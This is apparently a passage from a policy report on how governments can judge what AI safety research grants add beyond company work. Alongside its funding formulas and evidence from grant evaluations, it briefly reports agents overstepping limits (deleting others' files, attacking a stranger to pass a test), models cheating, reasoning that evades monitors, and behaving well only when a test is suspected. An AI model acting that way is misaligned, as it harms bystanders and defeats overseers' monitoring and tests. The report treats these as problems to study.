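Some people defend grants for mainstream reliability as a sensible choice for a government that doesn't know how dangerous AI will become. The work will be useful if AI causes mostly ordinary failures, and it may also help if the danger is greater.

A funder who expects mostly everyday failures can point to harm that is already happening, such as chatbots giving bad medical advice and agents deleting files that other people need. These failures are common enough for researchers to measure, so the funder can find out within a year or two whether a project reduced them. That check isn't available for research on a catastrophe that may never happen.

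Funders who fear catastrophe think companies will address many everyday failures but not the worst ones. CFG argues that industry is unlikely to prioritize a science of safe AI, and that today's main methods have basic limits. Trout adds that an accident at one company could damage the whole industry, as the 1979 Three Mile Island accident damaged nuclear power. If a disaster would cost five equal companies a total of $50 billion in lost business, a company deciding whether to prevent it would count only its own $10 billion loss. Trout also expects the founders of young AI companies to be overconfident about such risks.

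Suppose a government gives some weight to both views. It can compare projects with this formula:

expected addition = a × [(1 − p) × E + p × C]

Here p is the chance that AI poses a catastrophic risk. C is a project's value if it does, and E is the project's value if AI causes only everyday failures. The term a is the share of that value that companies would not have supplied. The table uses invented values for three projects that cost the same.

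| Project | E | C | a | Addition if p is 5% | If p is 20% | If p is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream reliability | 100 | 20 | 10% | 9.6 | 8.4 | 6.8 |
| Everyday harms that companies neglect | 60 | 10 | 70% | 40.3 | 35.0 | 28.0 |
| Research on catastrophic risks | 0 | 150 | 80% | 6.0 | 24.0 | 48.0 |

If the government ignored a, the share of a project's value that companies would not have supplied, it would choose mainstream reliability at all three levels of risk. At 20%, for example, mainstream reliability would score 84, against 50 for neglected everyday harms and 30 for catastrophic risks. Once a is included, mainstream reliability never comes first. At 20%, it would come first only if its a were above about 42%, rather than the 10% in the table.

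The optimist favours work on common failures that customers notice, but companies have the most reason to fix those failures, so public money may add the least there. The optimist still needn't fund research on catastrophe, because at a 5% chance of catastrophe, the best project in the table deals with everyday harms that companies neglect, such as harm to people who aren't their customers. A government that wanted a hedge could split its money between that project and research on catastrophic risks.

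A better argument for the hedge is that it gives a government people and equipment it can later use for other work. The institute's team was testing cyberattack skills in July, and within three months the institute had produced a detailed study of why a model disobeyed its limits. It could not have done that so quickly if it had started hiring after the incident. But a team that studied neglected harms would also acquire many of the necessary skills, so the argument supports having public experts more than it supports assigning them to problems that companies already cover.

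### Does everyday research help with severe risks?

Supporters of mainstream reliability research can reply that the table separates everyday and catastrophic failures too sharply. If both have the same causes, research on everyday failures might be worth far more than 20 in a dangerous world.

The Mythos 5 incident gives this reply some support. An agent that deletes a colleague's files to free up space and one that attacks a stranger to pass a test both put finishing the task ahead of other people's interests. If Järviniemi and colleagues are right about the cause, a company that stopped rewarding this kind of reasoning might prevent both failures. The results Anthropic published in August, on models that learned to cheat and then misbehaved more seriously, also support this reply.

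Better monitoring could help with both kinds of failure too. In one Anthropic incident, the company's after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. A monitor that could detect such faulty reasoning would be useful to an ordinary business, and more so to anyone trying to detect a model with dangerous aims.

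Other evidence suggests that the overlap is limited. When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack in the simulated challenges, its reasoning mostly referred to practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account, rather than the harm the attack would do. Customers like agents that get around obstacles. Research that made agents better at finishing difficult tasks could improve everyday reliability but also make such attacks more common.

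CFG warns that companies present gains in ability as progress on safety. It also argues that current methods often suppress dangerous abilities instead of removing them. A model trained this way could behave well with ordinary customers, but someone who knew how to restore the dangerous abilities could still use them.

Tests might also exaggerate the overlap. If training teaches a model to behave well whenever it suspects a test, its scores for everyday cheating and serious attacks will improve together, even if neither problem has gone away. Claude Opus 5 did worse than Opus 5.5 both in Gray Swan's tests of cheating and in the institute's simulated attacks (1% of runs, compared with none for Opus 5.5). A common cause could explain this, but so could the newer model being better at recognising tests, and two models from one company are too few to show a pattern.

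Greater reliability could increase total harm by encouraging people to rely on agents more. If an agent fails half as often but people give it three times as many tasks, the number of failures rises by 50%. In everyday work, the extra benefits may outweigh the extra failures, but a funder concerned with rare, severe failures would want to know what powers people had given the agents along with the tasks.

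Even a strong overlap would not by itself make a mainstream grant a good hedge. Suppose everyday reliability research were just as useful against catastrophe as research aimed at it, so that C was 150 for both. With a 20% chance of catastrophic risk, the reliability project's total value would rise from 84 to 110. Companies would still supply nine-tenths of that, so the grant would add 11, less than half of the 24 from research on catastrophic risks. Companies would already be protecting people against catastrophe by improving their products.

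A public funder could add more by paying for research that companies have less reason to do, on whether training for reliability also makes models less likely to harm outsiders. For example, researchers could compare models before and after a company trains them not to cheat on office tasks, to see whether the training also reduces attacks on outsiders in tests that the models don't recognise as tests. The company would need to share both versions and let the researchers publish the result, even if it showed no improvement.

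## How can a funder estimate what a grant adds?

A funder choosing between safety projects needs to estimate the extra useful results each grant would cause. Most of the numbers will be guesses, but making each guess separately still helps, because one or two of them usually determine the estimate, and the funder can then check those.

### Six steps

1. Define the result so precisely that an outsider could tell whether it exists. "Progress on robustness" is too vague. "A published defence that halves the success rate of a named type of attack by the end of 2028" is clear enough.
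2. Estimate V, the value of the result if nobody else would produce it, and s, the chance that the team succeeds.
3. Estimate c, the chance that a company would produce a usable equivalent in time, which means before the result stops being useful.
4. For cases where a company would produce it, estimate T, the value of having the result earlier, and O, the value of having it in the open.
5. Subtract W, the expected value of what the researchers would have done without the grant.
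6. Add R, the value of any other change in what companies do because of the grant. R is negative if they drop useful work.

Together, the steps give

expected addition = s × [(1 − c) × V + c × (T + O)] − W + R

The unit can be anything the funder cares about, such as attacks prevented, as long as it is the same for every project.

It is easy to get c wrong, because it applies only to cases where the team succeeds. Suppose a university team would solve 30 out of 100 problems and companies would solve 52. Because some problems are easy for everyone, companies might solve 24 of the team's 30. In that case c is 80% (24 out of 30), even though companies would solve only 52% of all the problems.

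T is easy to calculate if a result does the same amount of good every month until it goes out of date. A defence worth 100 over 30 months does about 3.3 a month, so having it three months early is worth 10. If the defence were still worth 100 in total but new models made it useless after 12 months, the same three months would be worth 25. A company version that came after those 12 months would be too late to do any good.

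Researchers who don't get a grant seldom stop working, so W, the value of what they would do without it, is rarely zero. They may find another funder for the same project, change topic or join a company. The funder should value that work in the same way as the work the grant would support, allowing for the chance that a company would have done it anyway.

R covers only what the other terms leave out. When the team succeeds, c already accounts for the version a company would have made, so subtracting the company's abandoned project would count it twice. The more serious risk is that a company gives up its own attempt and the team then fails. In the example, companies would have solved 28 of the 70 problems the team fails to solve. If they abandon a tenth of those attempts because they expect the university to succeed, the world loses about three solutions for every 100 grants, minus whatever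 the companies' engineers achieve instead.

### Two invented grants

Suppose a funder can afford only one of two grants that cost the same, grant A for robustness or grant B for multi-agent safety. All the inputs are invented, and W and R are zero for now.

| | Grant A: robustness | Grant B: multi-agent safety |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the result (V) | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of success (s) | 30% | 10% |
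| Chance a company would do it anyway (c) | 80% | 15% |
| Value of earlier arrival (T) | 10 | 10 |
| Addition where no company would do it | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| Addition from earlier arrival | 2.4 | 0.15 |
| **Total if the company would share its version** | **8.4** | **8.65** |
| Addition from openness, if O is 50 | 12.0 | 0.75 |
| **Total if the company's version would stay private** | **20.4** | **9.4** |

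If companies would share what they find, the grants add almost the same amount. B's result is much less likely to exist without public money, but B is only a third as likely to succeed as A.

The last two rows assume that a company would keep its version private, so the public would get only half the value of the result. That loss of 50 adds to the 10 lost through delay. Grant A then adds more than twice as much as grant B, although A is in the more crowded area. The logarithmic rule would have favoured B because, other things being equal, it favours areas that have received less money.

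The next table starts from the totals of 8.4 and 8.65 and changes one input at a time.

| Change | Grant A | Grant B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 8.65 |
| A company is 20 percentage points more likely to do the work | 3.0 | 6.85 |
| The chance of success doubles | 16.8 | 17.3 |
| Earlier arrival is worth 20 | 10.8 | 8.8 |
| The company's version would stay private (O is 50) | 20.4 | 9.4 |

For grant A, openness matters most. A adds more than B if the public would lose more than about 1.1 out of 100 through secrecy. If the public would lose 50, the chance that a company would do the work hardly matters, because A would still add 18 if a company were certain to do it, while B could add no more than 10 even if no company would. A funder with a week for enquiries should therefore spend it finding out what companies would share, and make sure that A's team is free to publish.

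For grant B, the chance of success matters most. With O at 50, B would overtake A if that chance were above about 22% rather than 10%. Experts could easily disagree by that much about a young field.

The funder can also look for a team whose methods differ from the companies'. Delaney and colleagues suggest that funders might back research that makes different bets, to make society's safety investments more varied. If A's team used an approach so different that its successes overlapped with the companies' only by chance, c would fall from 80% to 52%. A would then add about 16 instead of 8.4, even if companies shared everything.

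Including W could reverse the ranking only if the two teams' alternative work differed greatly in value. When O is 50, A leads by 11, so B would rank first only if the work A's researchers would otherwise have done was worth at least 11 more than the work B's researchers would otherwise have done.

### What rejected applicants do next

The most direct evidence on W comes from applicants whom a funder turned down. Comparing all of them with all the winners would mislead, because funders try to pick the strongest applicants. *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019) avoided much of this problem by comparing firms that just won a grant with firms that just missed one.

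The Department of Energy runs competitions for small firms with new energy technologies. On average, each has 11 applicants and fewer than two winners. Officials rank the applicants without knowing how many will receive money, and a separate office decides how many to fund. If it funds two, the firms ranked second and third may be almost equally good, but only one gets a grant. Howell used data on more than 4,500 firms that applied between 1995 and 2013 to compare firms just above and just below the cut-off, a method economists call regression discontinuity.

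A first-stage grant of up to $150,000 raised a firm's later patents, weighted by citations, by about 250%. Second-stage grants of up to $1 million roughly doubled the same measure, so they did much less per dollar. The second-stage figure is less reliable because there were too few applicants to compare firms on either side of the cut-off.

The effect of a first-stage grant on patents shrank by about 20% for each award the firm had already won. NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, an overview of Howell's research, reports that the early grants did not crowd out private capital on average, but that awards to larger firms with many grants seem to crowd it out. Alonso-Borrego and colleagues had left open whether repeat winners use subsidies for projects they would have paid for themselves, and in this programme some apparently did. A safety funder could look for the same pattern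 by recording how many public grants each applicant already has.

In 2011, Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren used a similar approach to study grants to American health researchers. They found that a standard grant of about $1.7 million led to only about one more publication over five years, an increase of 7%. They suggested that researchers who missed a grant often found money elsewhere. That would make W nearly as large as the value of the funded work. But a charity that funds a rejected project has less money for other people's projects, so a grant may add more to the field than to the winner's own output.

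Winning a grant may also help a team by making it look good to other backers. In a European scheme for small firms, some applicants received an official mark of quality but no money. Santoleri et al. found that these firms' performance did not improve, which suggests that the money helped winners more than the recognition did. In AI safety, official approval might matter more if it persuaded a company to give a team access to its models.

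The same method can help a funder decide how to write a call for proposals. The US Air Force ran some competitions on narrow topics, such as a replacement for silver paint on aircraft, and others in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force would need. According to NBER, winning an open competition increased patenting and the chance that the military would adopt the technology, while winning a narrow one had no measurable effect. A ministry that funds only the gaps on an existing list may therefore miss projects that would add more, though AI safety research may not respond in the same way as military technology.

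Comparisons at the cut-off show little about the top-ranked applicant, who may have had the best chance of finding other money. They also measure only what happens to applicants. If a team with a grant finds a defence and a team that just missed out does not, the whole defence counts as the grant's effect, even if a company was a month from finding it. The method can therefore help estimate s and W, but not c.

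### Choosing winners by lottery

If a funder picks winners at random, the losers show what the winners would probably have done without the money. Nesta, a British innovation charity, tried this in the Manchester area in 2009 and 2010. It offered small firms £4,000 vouchers to hire creative businesses such as web designers, and each firm had to add at least £1,000 of its own. What Works Growth reports that 150 of the 672 eligible firms were randomly chosen to receive a voucher and 301 others served as the comparison group.

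*Creative Credits* (Bakhshi, Edwards and colleagues, 2013) found that about 12% of the firms without a voucher went ahead with their project, compared with about 96% of those with one. So roughly one funded project in eight would have happened without the voucher.

The benefits were less clear. Six months after the projects ended, 72% of voucher firms had recently introduced a new product or service, compared with 56% of the others. At twelve months, the figures were 71% and 63%, and the gap was small enough to be due to chance. If Nesta had stopped measuring at six months, it would have reported a clear success. But 77% of the voucher firms that answered at twelve months still expected further sales benefits, so even a year may have been too short.

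Such experiments are rare. Frontier Economics' *Rapid Evidence Review of Counterfactual Methodologies to Evaluate Research & Innovation Programmes* (2024) found only one evaluation of a research or innovation programme with random selection built into its design. The review was not exhaustive, and the evaluation it found was not Nesta's.

Some funders already use lotteries for other reasons, such as fairness. The British Academy awards its small research grants by lottery among applications that pass a quality check. According to Research Information's *British Academy extends partial randomisation trial*, more than 1,100 people applied in one recent round, and about 60% of applicants usually pass the check. That would put around 660 applicants in the draw, and an evaluator could follow both the winners and the losers.

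Most AI safety programmes are much too small to detect a grant's effect by comparing teams with and without one. Suppose 20% of teams would produce a usable result without a grant and 30% would with one. To have a 90% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, a funder would need about 390 teams with grants and 390 without. At $300,000 each, the grants would cost $117 million, almost 12 times the size of the multi-agent fund that Google DeepMind announced.

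The cost of a study depends heavily on which outcome it measures. Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023), in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?*, give the example of a call that receives 100 applications and funds ten. A study of the applications, such as one testing whether a lottery attracts more ambitious ones, has 100 cases, while a study of what the funded projects produce has ten. Major scientific advances are the hardest outcome to study because they are very rare and take years to appear.

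Small programmes can also make risky grants look bad. If a funder gave ten grants like B, each with a 10% chance of success, there would be a 35% chance that all ten failed. For ten grants like A, the chance would be under 3%. An evaluator who counted successes might conclude that B's area was hopeless even though the funder had estimated the grants' chances correctly.

### Measuring a whole field

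An evaluator has to look beyond the applicants to find out whether public money displaces company results. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) did this for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*. They divided the research into areas defined by a disease, a scientific approach and a year, then traced the links from each area to the patents of drug and biotechnology companies from 1980 to 2012.

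NIH committees score applications, and each institute within NIH funds the best-scoring ones until its money runs out. Luck plays a large part in which applications near the cut-off get funded. If an area has ten applications just above or below the cut-off, we would expect about five to win. If seven win, the area has received two more grants than expected, for reasons that have little to do with how promising it is. Azoulay and colleagues used these windfalls to separate the effect of the money from that of the area's promise.

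They then traced grants to the papers they supported, and those papers to the company patents that cited them. But a company might cite a public paper in a patent it would have filed anyway. So they also counted related company patents that did not cite NIH-funded work, and measured how the total changed. If public research had merely replaced company research, the total would not have risen.

An extra $10 million of NIH funding led to 2.7 more company patents, after allowing for crowding out. About half of the resulting patents were for diseases other than the one the grant targeted, so an evaluator who looked only at that disease would have missed them. A safety evaluator could make the same mistake by judging a grant for multi-agent research only by its effect on multi-agent systems.

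AI safety has no equally good record of how companies use public research, because a company can use a published defence without filing a patent or citing the paper. An evaluator could instead count how often companies' technical reports cite public research, or how often their open-source software uses publicly funded tools, but both counts would miss any use that companies don't disclose.

Funders can make simpler comparisons between fields. In the evaluations Frontier Economics reviewed, the most common method was difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time in a funded group and an unfunded one. Suppose companies adopt ten new defences a year in each of two areas. After a government funds one area, the figure rises to 25 there and to 18 in the other. A funder using this method would attribute seven of the extra defences a year to the funding, assuming the two areas would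 otherwise have grown equally.

That assumption is risky in AI safety, where one incident can make companies take up a topic within weeks. If only one area receives money, the evaluator can instead compare it with a combination of several unfunded areas that together followed the same path before the funding began. But research on one topic often helps with others, so the unfunded areas may benefit too, which would make the grant look less useful than it was.

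### Who would have owned the result?

A university team that loses public money may do similar work for a company. Howell and four co-authors studied what happened when researchers at 22 American universities lost federal funding. NBER reports that the cuts doubled a researcher's chance of being an inventor on a patent and reduced the number of papers, especially basic and highly cited ones. This was partly because researchers shifted to private funders, whose contracts often gave the funders rights over the results.

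This evidence suggests that O can be large even when the researchers would have done much the same work without the grant. It doesn't give a value for O in AI safety, because AI companies also publish some of their tools and findings. To estimate O for grant A, the funder could list earlier company defences that outsiders know about and check how many were described in enough detail for others to use. This estimate would probably be too low, because the list would omit defences that companies kept entirely secret.

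### Asking applicants and experts

The cheapest way to estimate W is to ask applicants what they would do without the money. The UK government lists self-assessment among methods for evaluating research, but applicants have an obvious reason to say that nothing would happen. Geoff Mulgan, then Nesta's chief executive, complained in the foreword to *Creative Credits* that the worst evaluations just asked recipients whether they had found their grants useful.

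Recipients can also give a grant too little credit. One firm in Nesta's trial credited its sales growth to a staff member who was good with social media, not to the voucher. The web business it had hired with the voucher pointed out that their project had introduced the firm to social media.

Applicants find it harder to slant their answers to factual questions. A funder can ask which other funders have seen the proposal, whether the team has started work and which members have other job offers. It can also ask rejected applicants a year later what they did. If 5% of applicants had said they would go ahead without a grant and 12% of the rejected ones did so, the funder would know roughly how much to adjust the next applicants' answers.

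To estimate V and s, the funder could ask experts, such as the 53 who rated research areas for O'Brien and colleagues. All but one considered at least one area both important and tractable. That may show real opportunities, but the survey mainly invited people who had written key papers in the areas concerned, and they may be more hopeful than other experts. The ratings also can't be used directly in the formula, because agreeing that $10 million would bring significant progress is not the same as estimating the probability that a particular team will succeed. The funder would have to ask for that probability.

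### Forecasts that a funder can score

None of these methods measures c for a single grant, so the funder has to forecast what companies will do and learn from its mistakes. The 2024 forecast by Delaney and colleagues was partly wrong within a year, but it was hard to score because it gave no probabilities or exact deadlines. It also left out the values of companies' leaders and staff, because their effect on the choice of research was unclear.

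An example of a scorable forecast is "an 80% chance that at least one of five named companies publishes a defence meeting this definition by the end of 2028". One common score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The 80% forecast would score 0.04 if the event happened and 0.64 if it did not. A forecaster who always said 50% would score 0.25 every time, so anyone with useful knowledge should average less than that.

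The funder should test these forecasts on the applications it rejects rather than the projects it funds. Once a university team has published a defence, companies may stop looking for one, and nobody can tell what they would have found. If a funder receives 100 applications and supports 20, it can check whether companies solve the problems in the other 80, leaving out any that another funder pays for. The rejected projects may differ from the funded ones, but the results would show whether the funder tends to expect too much or too little from companies.

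### What official guidance asks for

The *Green Book* (2026), the UK Treasury's guide to judging spending proposals, requires officials to compare every option with "business as usual", which is what they expect to happen if the government does nothing new. This benchmark must stay on the shortlist even if it fails to meet the proposal's objectives.

For a safety grant, business as usual has to include what companies are likely to achieve. An official who looked only at today's situation might write that no defence exists. That would treat c as zero, so grant A would appear to add 30 rather than 8.4.

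Officials must also correct for optimism bias, the tendency to underestimate costs and delays and overestimate benefits. Cutting both chances of success by a third would not change the ranking of A and B. But if B's supporters are more optimistic than A's because their field is newer, B needs the larger correction. The guide also calls for switching values, which show how far an assumption can change before an option stops being good value. The figures of 1.1 for openness and 22% for B's chance of success are similar, but show when one grant overtakes the other.

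The Green Book counts only the value that a proposal brings to UK residents, a rule that fits AI safety badly. A defence that protects chatbot users everywhere would mostly benefit people outside the UK, which has less than 1% of the world's population. If the same share of the benefits goes abroad for both grants, the rule does not affect the choice between them, but it could make either look like poor value compared with a new road.

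The Magenta Book covers evaluation after a project has begun. The government revised it in May 2026, according to Civil Service's *Major shift in government evaluation as Magenta Book is updated* (2026). A summary of the changes by the UK government (2026) lists additionality among the things an evaluation determines. It also encourages evaluators to register their plans in advance, in proportion to the project's size. A safety funder could register its definition of the result and its forecasts of company research at the same time, so that nobody could redefine success later.

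The effort should match the sum at stake. A few hours on the six steps and some phone calls may be enough for a $300,000 grant. Britain's £120 million allocation to the AI Security Institute would justify designing an evaluation before the money is paid out. Any grants programme within it should keep every applicant's scores and ask applicants for permission to contact them later, because an evaluator may be unable to get either afterward.

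### Records that only companies have

The evaluations by Howell, Azoulay and colleagues, and Bakhshi and colleagues cover energy, medicine and small businesses, so none shows what an AI safety grant added. Britain has an obvious place to publish an evaluation of AI safety grants. DSIT, the government's science department, says the national research funder UKRI regularly publishes evaluations of its programmes, which the department then records on a public register.

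Even a well-designed evaluation of safety grants would lack information that companies hold:

- When did they solve a problem internally, and how long did they wait before publishing the solution or using it? The answer would help to estimate both c and T.
- Which projects did they drop, and did a public project influence the decision? Without this, R is mostly guesswork.
- Which outside research do they use in their products and in their own safety work?
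- Which results did they decide to keep private, and could others have used them? Grant A's value depends more on this than on anything else.

Companies have good reasons to withhold some information about their safety projects, since it could help attackers or competitors. They could instead give an independent auditor a dated summary each year, for release after two or three years. By then, much of it would be harmless, but a funder could still use it to check old forecasts.

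A company might leave embarrassing projects out of its summary, or describe them so vaguely that nobody could match them to a grant. A public funder that gives a company money or early access to research could require an accurate summary in return. The funder would have less influence over a company that wants neither, and could offer it only the prospect of better-chosen public research.
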